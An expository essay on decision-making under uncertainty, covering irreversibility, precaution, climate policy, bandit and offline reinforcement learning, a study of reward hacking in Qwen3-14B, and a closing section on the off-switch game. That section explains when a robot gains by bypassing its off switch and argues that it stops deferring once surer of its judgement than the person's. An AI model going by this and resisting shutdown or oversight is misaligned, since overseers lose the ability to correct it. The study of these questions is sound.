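Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that the prospect of information makes an agent less willing to take a step it cannot reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It does not depend on risk aversion, so it applies even to an agent that cares only about its average payoff. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives. In the example it is 36, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it.

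In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the resulting rule that investors should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here deferring costs 1 and the information is worth 36.

Waiting can be better than building now even if the information it brings is fairly poor. Suppose a test next period will indicate whether the project is good, but is right only 60% of the time. After a favourable result, the project has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80) = 25.2. The agent gets this result half the time and otherwise doesn't build, so waiting is worth 12.6, still more than the 10 from building now.

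The effect weakens if the agent can undo the project. If it could demolish a bad project next period and lose only k instead of 80, building now would be worth 50 − k/2, which is more than 45 when k is below 10. An agent that loses little by correcting its mistakes should act now, even though it expects to learn.

An agent that wants to keep its options open may have to act now, because inaction can also have permanent effects. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives the example of the ozone layer. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, until 1987. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in 1974, cutting emissions would probably have looked unjustified, because a catastrophe seemed unlikely and the cuts were expensive. Treich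 objects that such an analysis leaves out how hard the damage was to reverse and how much scientists were likely to learn.

Cutting emissions can involve irreversible steps too, such as building equipment that has no other use. The irreversibility effect then gives a reason to wait as well as a reason to cut now, and which is stronger depends on how hard each mistake would be to undo.

### Epstein's condition

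The project offers only two choices, to build or not. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general condition that also covers choices of degree, such as how much land to develop. The agent chooses an amount x, then sees some evidence, and then makes a second choice y. If π is its posterior over the possible states z, the best it can do after seeing the evidence is

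J(x, π) = max over y of Σ π(z) × U(x, y, z),

where x may limit the available values of y. At the best x, a small change makes no difference on average, so the average of ∂J/∂x over the possible posteriors is zero.

Better evidence, in Blackwell's sense, spreads the possible posteriors further apart without changing their average. The effect on x depends on how ∂J/∂x responds to this spread:

- If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, spreading the posteriors lowers its average, so the agent chooses a smaller x or leaves it unchanged.
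- If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, spreading the posteriors raises its average, so the agent chooses a larger x or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x is neither, the change can go either way, depending on the prior and the evidence.

In one of Epstein's applications, x is the amount of farmland a planner leaves intact. The planner can pave a field now or later but cannot turn a road back into a farm. Suppose one more field will be worth 4 more than a road if food becomes scarce and 6 less if it doesn't, with equal chances. If the planner learns nothing, the expected difference is −1, so the planner will pave the field later and gain nothing from waiting. If the planner learns which case holds, keeping the field is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. The value of an extra field is the larger of zero and the expected difference, which is a convex function of the planner's beliefs. Expecting better evidence therefore favours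 leaving more farmland intact.

Epstein also found a case where the irreversibility effect can fail. People cannot get back money they have spent, so one might expect them to spend less when they will soon know more about their investments. In Epstein's model, a person decides how much to save, then learns something about the return on an investment, and then decides how much to invest. The utility of consuming c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c when γ is 1, where γ is the person's relative risk aversion. The square-root utility used for the coin bets has a γ of 0.5.

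Suppose the information is worth as much to the saver as a sure 10% increase in what the savings will buy. Each unit saved now buys 10% more. But the saver will also be richer, so each unit of consumption will add less utility. Since marginal utility is c^(−γ), the value of saving one more unit changes by a factor of

1.1 × 1.1^(−γ) = 1.1^(1−γ).

This is an increase of about 5% when γ is 0.5 and a decrease of about 9% when γ is 2. The prospect of better information therefore increases saving if γ is below 1, reduces it if γ is above 1, and has no effect if γ is 1.

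The planner and the saver differ in how their first choice affects the future. Courbage, Rey and Treich explain in *Prevention and precaution* that the irreversibility effect holds in general if the first choice matters later only by limiting later options. When the choice also changes later welfare directly, as saving does, whether the effect holds depends on the details. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but confirms that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

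### When harm builds up with use

Many health and environmental risks grow with past exposure. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, mention asbestos, radiation and carbon dioxide. In their two-period model, society consumes an amount c₁ of a possibly toxic good now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the first amount is still harmful in the second period, when each unit of accumulated exposure causes damage x. Society does not know x, but will see some evidence about it before choosing c₂. It chooses c₁ to maximise

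u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E(v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | evidence)],

where u and v are its utility functions for the two periods.

Better evidence affects current consumption, c₁, in two opposing ways. Society can "learn then act", using a lot of the good later if it seems safe and little if it seems dangerous. This makes society better off on average, so it has less reason to worry about the future and can consume more now. But its later exposure will vary more with the evidence, and reassuring evidence may lead it to use large amounts of something that is in fact harmful. This makes the second period riskier from today's perspective, which gives society a reason to consume less now.

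The second effect depends on prudence, a concept the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990. A prudent agent saves more when its future income becomes riskier. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility, so its marginal utility at consumption c is 1/c, and it will receive a future income of 100. One more unit of income is then worth 1/100 = 0.01. If its income will instead be 50 or 150 with equal chances, one more unit is worth 0.5/50 + 0.5/150 = 0.0133 on average, so the agent has a stronger reason to save. This happens whenever marginal utility is convex, meaning that v has a positive third derivative.

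Absolute risk aversion A and absolute prudence P are

A(c) = −v″(c)/v′(c) and P(c) = −v‴(c)/v″(c).

Gollier and colleagues show that better future information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence, P, is at least twice risk aversion, A. With the utility function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Epstein's savings model has the same threshold.

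| Relative risk aversion | Utility | 2A | P | Effect of better future information on present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 2√c | 1/c | 1.5/c | Falls |
| γ = 1 | ln c | 2/c | 2/c | None |
| γ = 2 | −1/c | 4/c | 3/c | Rises |

A highly risk-averse society should therefore do less to prevent harm now if it expects to learn more, at least when it can fully adjust later. Knowing that it will be better informed later greatly reassures such a society, and in this case the reassurance outweighs its prudence, even though risk aversion usually makes people careful.

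The condition P ≥ 2A is also sufficient when the possible damage is small or can take only two values. For other risks, it is sufficient for a family of utility functions that includes those in the table. For any utility function outside this family, better information increases present use under some risks and reduces it under others.

It is hard to say which side of the threshold real societies are on. Gollier and colleagues report that statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that γ would have to be about 30 to explain the high returns on shares relative to bonds. If γ is anywhere near that high, their model does not support extra prevention when harm is reversible.

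Irreversibility can change this result. Gollier and colleagues added the constraint that c₂ cannot be negative, so society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. In their numerical example, the damage per unit is equally likely to be high or low, and γ is 0.5. If society expects evidence that will shift the probability of high damage to 30% or 70%, it cuts present use from 10 units to less than 2. The cut is smaller without the constraint.

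With logarithmic utility, evidence affects present use only if it is strong enough to make the constraint matter, and then it favours caution. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, so somewhat better evidence can reduce present use slightly, but even better evidence increases it.

The curvature of the damage also matters. Courbage and colleagues describe a climate model by Ulph and Ulph (1997) in which utility and damage are both quadratic. A quadratic utility function has a third derivative of zero, so an agent with this function is risk-averse but has no prudence. In this model, better future information leads to higher emissions now.

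### What the precautionary principle rules out

Governments have adopted the precautionary principle for decisions of this kind. Under the best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

Read literally, the principle rules out one argument for delay but sets no standard for how much prevention is enough. The principle is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. For example, an agent that will learn nothing about its project should build now, even though it is quite likely to lose 80.

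The prospect of learning more can justify waiting. Suppose a sea wall is worth 100 if the sea rises and wastes 80 if it doesn't, the two outcomes are equally likely, and a study due next year will settle which one to expect. Building now has an expected value of 10 and waiting has an expected value of 45, so a government that ignored the study and built now would give up 35. A defender of the precautionary principle could reply that the wall is not "cost-effective" until building it is better than waiting, but then the principle would add nothing to a cost-benefit analysis that includes the value of keeping options open.

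The case for the precautionary principle is stronger when the damage is permanent and the preventive measure is easy to reverse. Waiting then removes the more valuable option, which is to prevent the damage, as it may have done with the ozone layer. Courbage and colleagues describe precaution as a cautious, temporary decision made while the science is incomplete, and prevention as a way of dealing with a risk whose probability is stable.

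Gollier and colleagues test a more demanding interpretation, that society should do at least as much prevention now if it expects better information as it would if it expected none. Their results support this only under the conditions on prudence, possibly combined with irreversibility. It therefore matters whether a legal text requires the damage to be irreversible. The Rio Declaration covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, so it includes reversible harm, for which only the comparison of prudence with risk aversion is relevant. France's Barnier law of 1995 requires the damage to be both serious *and* irreversible, which brings it closer to the cases where the irreversibility effect applies.

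Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, notes that the precautionary principle conflicts with another sensible maxim, "look before you leap". He lists several considerations that can still favour acting early. Delay may leave society more vulnerable, early measures may preserve flexibility, and poorly understood risks are hard to insure. Uncertainty about how well off future generations will be can also raise the value of preventing long-term harm. He recommends weighing these considerations in a cost-benefit analysis instead of relying on either maxim.

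Politicians may also have weaker reasons to keep options open than society does. In the model in *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, decision-makers apply the precautionary principle more often if they will also make the later decision, and elected decision-makers apply it less often than would be best for society.

### How much does expected learning change climate policy?

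The ability to learn more later can justify either stricter or laxer climate policies today, as Webster (2000) shows in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*. People often argue for delay because scientists will know more later, but that alone does not justify waiting. Because the effect can go either way, economists have tried to estimate it with models that combine the economy and the climate.

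In early models, expecting to learn more had little or no effect on present emissions. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be because many of them assumed logarithmic utility and no irreversibility, the combination for which theory predicts no effect.

Uncertainty itself can substantially affect present policy. In *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, Jensen and Traeger (2013) used a version of DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus. In it, uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, raised the best present carbon tax by about 25%.

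Jensen and Traeger (2025), in *Structure, shocks, and speed*, distinguish two opposing effects that expecting to learn about climate sensitivity has on this tax. As evidence accumulates, the range of plausible climate sensitivities narrows, which reduces the extra tax that uncertainty justifies. But each new piece of evidence can also move the best estimate up or down, and the prospect of these shifts increases that extra tax. They add that seemingly similar ways of modelling learning can give very different results, so no single model's estimate is conclusive.

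The timing of learning can matter more when investment is slow and costly to speed up. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, consider a world in which people find out only later in the century how much carbon they can still emit. The cheapest strategy is then to invest more in cutting emissions early than if the limit were known from the start, because waiting would risk having to make very large cuts in a hurry.

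Learning can be valuable even if it hardly changes what people should do now. *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) estimates that learning about the economic damage from warming is worth $750 billion. Most of this value could come from better decisions later.

### What ambiguity aversion adds

An agent that dislikes ambiguity may be more cautious than one with a single probability, but the difference can disappear if the agent expects to learn more. Suppose the agent with the irreversible project thinks the probability of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, and follows maxmin expected utility.

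| | Value at probability 0.5 | Lowest value over the range 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −26 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then build | 9 | −23.4 |
| Wait and learn the truth, then choose | 45 | 27 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

If neither agent will learn anything, the one with the single probability builds and the maxmin agent never does. If both will know the truth next period, both wait and then make the same choice. (A maxmin agent may still avoid partial information that would widen its range, but here the information is complete.)

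*Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2022) found a similarly small difference in climate policy. It uses a version of the smooth ambiguity rule in which the planner foresees how later planners will learn and respond. The planner treats yearly temperature swings as ordinary risk but is more averse to uncertainty about climate sensitivity. The outcome is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton. This is also the best carbon tax if policy is otherwise optimal.

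Ambiguity aversion changes this cost in two ways. It makes the planner give more weight to cases in which the climate is very sensitive, which always favours a higher tax. It also gives the planner a further reason to prepare for an uncertain future, although in principle this effect could lower the tax instead of raising it. In the main version of the model, raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 increased the social cost of carbon in 2015 by less than $4 a ton.

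Other studies have found much larger effects, and Jensen and Traeger offer two explanations. Some of those studies fix future policy in advance, so nobody responds if the climate proves very sensitive. Others use robust rules close to maxmin, which correspond to infinite ambiguity aversion in the smooth model. One such study, by Barnett and colleagues (2020), also assumed no learning and found an economically significant increase in the social cost of carbon.

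The effect is small only if governments adapt to what they learn. Jensen and Traeger found that ambiguity aversion raised the social cost of carbon by almost 150% under conditions far from the best policy, with high atmospheric carbon and great uncertainty about climate sensitivity. A planner who expects later governments to ignore bad news should therefore be more cautious now, although it is debatable whether today's taxpayers should pay for those governments' expected failures.

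The 2022 model also leaves out "fat tails", meaning probabilities of extreme warming that decline only slowly as the warming increases. Including them could make ambiguity aversion more important. But *Learning and climate feedbacks* finds that observations near the average quickly count against extreme values of climate sensitivity, though estimating its exact value takes much longer. Some of the extra caution that fat tails justify could therefore be temporary.

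## Should a learning agent try what it knows least about or avoid it?

An agent waiting for a study's results will learn them whatever it does, but many agents learn only about the options they try. A doctor who never prescribes a new drug, for example, gets no evidence about it. An agent that avoids the options it knows least about may therefore never learn about them. Machine-learning researchers have proposed opposite rules for agents that learn this way, one favouring unfamiliar options and the other avoiding them.

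The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option gives a random reward whose average is fixed but unknown to the agent, and the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. The goal is to maximize total reward, so the agent has to balance exploration (gathering information about the options) against exploitation (using the information it already has).

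### A bonus or a penalty for ignorance

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has made t trials in all, n of them with a particular option. The optimistic rule, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives that option the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

and the agent picks the option with the highest score. The pessimistic rule, the lower confidence bound or LCB, subtracts the same term instead of adding it. The term shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. For a given number of trials, the probability that the true average lies above the optimistic score is at most 1/t⁴, and the same limit applies to the probability that it lies below the pessimistic one.

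Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials and option B has averaged 0.5 over 4. With t = 104, the term is 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B. The optimist scores A at 0.90 and B at 2.02, so it tries B. The pessimist scores A at 0.30 and B at −1.02, so it stays with A. Some of these scores fall outside the possible range for an average, 0 to 1, but the agent uses them only to rank the options. The pessimist's reasoning resembles maxmin expected utility because it compares the options by the lowest average each could plausibly have.

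Now suppose the agent gets more data on B, and B's average stays at 0.5. The table shows B's score minus A's.

| Trials of B | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.12 | −1.32 |
| 25 | +0.21 | −0.41 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

As the agents learn more about B, the optimist has less reason to try it and the pessimist has less reason to avoid it, until both judge B only by its lower average. If B's average had instead risen to 0.7 after 100 trials, the pessimist would score B at 0.37 and A at 0.27, and would switch to B. Learning more about an unfamiliar option may therefore make an agent more cautious about it if the agent had counted its ignorance in the option's favor, or bolder if it had counted its ignorance against the option.

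If the averages did not change, the optimist would try B 54 more times before returning to A, and would lose about 5.4 in total reward if A really is better by 0.1. The pessimist would never try B, so any data that could change its choice would have to come from elsewhere.

### When mistakes can be survived

The usual measure of success in a bandit problem is regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the best option's true average and the agent makes T choices,

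regret = T × μ* − sum of the true averages of the options it chose.

The optimist's regret grows slowly because every mistake teaches it something. Assume that each option's true average is within one bonus of its observed average. When the optimist picks option i, the score of i is at least as high as the best option's score, which is at least μ*. So

μ* ≤ observed average of i + bonus of i ≤ true average of i + 2 × bonus of i.

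If an option is worse than the best by Δ, the agent can therefore choose it only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which limits it to at most about 8 ln T / Δ² trials. Each of these trials loses Δ, so the total loss from that option is at most about 8 ln T / Δ.

For an option that is worse by 0.1, this limit is about 740 over 10,000 choices and 1,100 over a million. A pessimist stuck on that option would lose 1,000 and 100,000 respectively. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that the optimistic rule approaches the best option's performance at nearly the fastest rate any such algorithm can achieve.

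The guarantee concerns the total over many choices, so it is of little use to an agent with only a few left. With one choice left, the agent in the example would lose 0.1 on present estimates by trying B and could not use what it learned. Sentenac and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the agent has plenty of data on every option but one, about which it knows nothing. Over a short period, an optimistic agent may choose only that option, even though several of the others are good.

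The guarantee also assumes that the agent will still have the same options after a bad result. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that regret suits long-running settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. A clinical trial cannot give thousands of patients a harmful treatment while an algorithm learns, and a self-driving car has to be reliable from the start. A low average loss would not justify trying an option that could destroy the agent or kill a patient.

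### When the data are fixed

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to agents whose actions change the situation they face next. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In online reinforcement learning it gathers data by acting, while in offline learning it uses only records of past decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that offline learning is attractive when the environment includes patients, students or customers. People are hard to simulate and experiments can harm them, but an organisation can often record its normal operations without changing them.

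An offline agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the option again. Suppose a hospital has given one treatment 1,000 times, with a 60% success rate, and has given each of 50 others once. If each of those 50 has a true success rate of 30%, about 15 will have succeeded in their only trial. An optimist, or an agent that picks the highest average, will choose one of these 15. An online agent would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent would recommend the treatment to everyone. The pessimist correctly chooses the familiar treatment, because it scores that treatment at 0.48 and one with a single success at −2.73.

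The reasoning behind the optimist's guarantee also shows what a fixed dataset must contain for each rule to work. We again assume that the true averages are within one bonus of the observed ones, and we let g be any good option.

- The pessimist's choice is worse than g by at most twice the bonus of g.
- The optimist's choice is worse than g by at most twice the bonus of the option it chose.

The pessimist therefore needs enough data on one good option. The optimist needs enough data on every bad option that it might otherwise choose.

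The same contrast holds for policies that involve many steps. To measure how well a dataset covers a policy, researchers divide how often the policy would take each action in each situation by how often that combination appears in the data. If 10% of the policy's decisions are of a kind that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 10. The highest ratio, C, is the coverage coefficient. Jiang and Xie describe guarantees that limit the error in estimating a policy's value from n records to an amount proportional to √(C/n), so a policy with a coefficient of 10 needs ten times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

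A dataset can provide this kind of coverage even if no record in it matches the policy's whole sequence of decisions. If past decision-makers chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would match a given sequence. But if the same few situations keep recurring, even a moderately large dataset will contain many examples of both actions in each situation.

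With pessimism, the data need to cover well only the policy that the agent hopes to match. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives such a guarantee for problems with S situations and H steps. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount that grows no faster than √(H³SC/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. If the data cover even the best policy poorly, the bound is too loose to be of much use, and Steier advises against deploying a new policy until more data are available.

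### Why pessimism is not always best offline

Pessimism is not always the best rule. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that when an agent must pick one option using a fixed dataset, optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case performance. They also proved that any rule that is optimal in one environment does arbitrarily worse than it could in another, so no rule is best on every problem. For instance, if the data cover only bad options, a pessimistic rule will choose one of them, while an optimistic one will choose a good option that nobody tried.

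Xiao and colleagues still found a reason to favour pessimism, which is that this situation should be rare. Suppose five of ten options, picked at random, have plenty of data and the others have one trial each. The pessimist has a better guarantee than the optimist for at least 251 of the 252 possible selections of five. The only possible exception is the five worst options. Real datasets are not random selections, but if past decision-makers were reasonably competent, their records should include at least one good option.

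An agent that starts with a fixed dataset and then begins to act has reasons to follow both rules. Sentenac and colleagues recommend starting with pessimism and moving gradually towards optimism as the number of choices grows. They compare the agent with the best option and also with the policy that produced the data, because an organisation that replaces its policy does not want to do worse than before. Their algorithm makes this shift automatically and performs nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point, even if its period of use is not known in advance.

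### Penalising uncertainty after training

These theories treat uncertainty as a measure of how wrong an estimate might be, not of danger. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a learning system could use one signal for both purposes. The system controls a simulated robot arm and learns what to do from comparisons between pairs of movements. It trains ensembles to predict rewards, the results of actions and long-term value. During training, it adds a bonus for uncertainty when planning movements, and measures that uncertainty mostly by how much the members of these ensembles disagree.

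The uncertainty bonuses raised the system's average success over ten tasks from 62.6%, without any optimism, to 69.3%. Average success reached 76.1% when the system also chose optimistically which pairs of movements to have compared.

The researchers then reversed the sign of the bonus during evaluation on four tasks, so that the planner avoided uncertain movements.

| Task | Ordinary evaluation | With a penalty for uncertainty |
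|---|---|---|
| Pressing a coffee-machine button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Turning on a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Success fell sharply on three tasks and slightly on the fourth. The sizes of the drops are imprecise, because three of the penalised results had standard errors between 20 and 24 percentage points. Ordinary evaluation applies neither a bonus nor a penalty, and it uses the learned policy, whereas the penalised version uses the planner. Some of the loss may therefore come from the switch to the planner.

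Nabail and colleagues speculate that uncertainty in their system shows where exploration is useful but is not a reliable guide to risk. This may be because the system has to do unpredictable things to succeed. Touching a drawer handle is probably harder to predict than moving through empty space, so a planner that avoids disagreement may avoid the handle. Their measure of disagreement for actions and long-term value also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

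The result is a reason not to assume that an agent becomes safer by avoiding whatever its models disagree about. It doesn't show that uncertainty is unrelated to harm, because the scores counted only completed tasks. If a penalty had kept the arm from breaking something, the scores would not have reflected it.

### Learning offline without a penalty

An offline agent can also use neither the bonus nor the penalty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) return to the Bayesian approach of maximising expected reward over everything the agent is unsure of. Their example is a bandit with two options, from which the agent will choose 100 times once it is deployed. The dataset shows that one option succeeds half the time and contains nothing about the other.

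With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chooses the known option and expects 50 successes. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers every success rate for the unknown option equally likely. It could try that option once, keep it if it succeeds and otherwise return to the known one. After a success, the unknown option's predictive probability is 2/3, so the plan is worth

0.5 + 99 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 58.25 successes.

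A plan that kept learning would do better still. With only one choice left, the agent would be indifferent, as with single bets on coins. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unknown option was worse, and clearly better when that option was better.

The full method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to simulated robots and other control problems. It trains an ensemble of world models, which are learned simulators of the environment, and treats them as samples from the posterior over possible environments. The agent practises in these simulators and learns to adapt to whichever one it is in.

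Without a penalty, such agents tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. The error comes largely from the estimate of future reward that the agent adds at the end of each simulated run. Longer runs reduce the estimate's influence, because the agent discounts distant rewards. With a discount of 1% a step, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but 8% after 256. NEUBAY routinely simulates between 64 and 512 steps, but versions with short runs failed.

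Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. This fits the bandit example, because an agent has more to gain from departing from the data when the data contain few good actions.

The results show that an offline agent doesn't need an explicit penalty for uncertainty to perform well. But NEUBAY still ends a simulated run when its world models disagree too much, because disagreement is a sign that their predictions have become unreliable. The method also depends on the agent being free to experiment after deployment, which would be hard to accept if an untried option might injure someone.

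### Can conservative training make later training worse?

Developers of language models often train a model offline, on fixed data, and then continue training it online. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, reports that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking later. Reward hacking means earning a high score on an imperfect measure of success without doing the task correspondingly well.

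The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called β determined how strongly the training held each version to the original model's behaviour. They then trained these versions online on school-level maths problems, using the average score from an ensemble of three smaller models as the reward. They measured damage by how far this score outgrew the model's true accuracy, added up over the run.

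| β | Damage | Average disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rose with β, but the experiment covered only three settings and one family of models. It also did not isolate the effect of offline training, because β also affected the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point during online training.

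The damage measure has a more serious problem. It divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and counts only the periods when the reward ratio is higher. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two ratios reached about −3 million, which suggests that the model's measured accuracy started at or near zero. If so, almost any correct answer would put the accuracy ratio far ahead and hide any reward hacking. This alone could explain why that run had the lowest damage.

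The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, leaving online training with fewer ways to improve other than exploiting errors in the reward. But the entropy of the models' outputs, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three settings, and the formula in their proof implies that a higher β should increase entropy.

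The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that conservative offline training generally causes reward hacking. It does illustrate that staying close to familiar behaviour is different from avoiding measured uncertainty. The most conservative model gave the answers closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed most about those answers. Disagreement rose along with damage. If that pattern is real, disagreement was a warning sign here, unlike in the robot tasks.

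### Keeping both attitudes available

How much an agent should trust its old data depends on whether the new task resembles the old one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same recorded data but differing in how optimistic or pessimistic they are about uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was unchanged, and the most optimistic did best when the task had changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

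The paper's method, HiP3, trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from those that maximize predicted reward to those that minimize uncertainty, so it doesn't have to settle in advance how strongly to avoid uncertainty. Online, it treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem, picking one for each situation and training it further. The selection rule is itself optimistic, because it gives a bonus to policies seldom tried in similar situations.

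The tests used 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots. Scores were scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The researchers created the changed tasks by altering gravity, friction, noise and rewards.

| | Same tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| Next-best method in the main comparison | 71.9 | 59.4 |

In both cases, the next-best method ignored the recorded data and learned from scratch online. The other methods in this comparison all started from offline training and did worse on average. HiP3 also beat a single-policy version of itself on all 12 changed tasks, so keeping several policies seems to have mattered. Performance still dropped at the start of online training, which could be a serious problem outside a simulator.

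These results show that the best attitude to uncertainty depends on the task, but not that uncertainty is valuable in itself. The "optimistic" policies in the pool sought high predicted reward however uncertain the prediction was, and they received no bonus for uncertainty. As in the other robot experiments, the scores measured performance, not harm.

An agent can also avoid risks that come from chance while still exploring what it doesn't know. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a low cost but carries a small chance of a very high one, while the long route has a fixed cost within the safety limit. An agent that judged each route by its average cost in the worst cases sometimes took neither, probably because it had overestimated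 the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the estimate.

Their method, ORAC, keeps the same limit on worst-case costs for the final policy but explores with a separate, more optimistic policy. When exploring, it uses a high estimate of each action's reward and a low estimate of its worst-case cost, and it gives cost more weight whenever the cost estimate exceeds the limit. In the maze, this led the agent to the long, safe route. But using a low cost estimate means assuming that unfamiliar actions are fairly safe until experience shows otherwise, so the method is better suited to training in a simulator than to learning directly on patients.

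## Does an agent that grows surer of its goal stop deferring to people?

An agent in a bandit problem knows what counts as a reward and only has to find out which option gives the most. A robot assistant, by contrast, may know exactly what an action will do but not how much its owner wants the result. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the owner can reduce it by approving or vetoing the action. Some AI researchers hope this uncertainty will give powerful systems a reason to let people switch them off, but that reason may weaken as a system learns what people want.

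### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility and is considering an action. The action has a value U for the person, who knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot bypasses its off switch and goes ahead, which yields U.
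- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.
- **Defer.** The robot announces the action and waits. The person either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is therefore

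Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so Δ is 4.

Δ is a value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive before anything happens. It is never negative, as Good's theorem suggests, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Only the average of U matters when the robot must choose between acting and switching itself off, but the spread also matters once it can ask the person. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Δ rises as the curve widens and falls as the average moves away from zero.

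The robot has this incentive only because the person's decision depends on U. Suppose a faulty circuit would switch the robot off half the time, whatever U was. Waiting would then be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the circuit and act. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

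### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.0, which is still better than acting. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, it should stop deferring.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who errs one time in ten |
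|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. If the action is good with probability p and the person judges it correctly with probability r, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p + r − 1). Deferring is better when r is greater than p, so the robot stops deferring once it is surer of its own judgement than of the person's. A language model faces a similar comparison when deciding whether to pass a question to a human expert.

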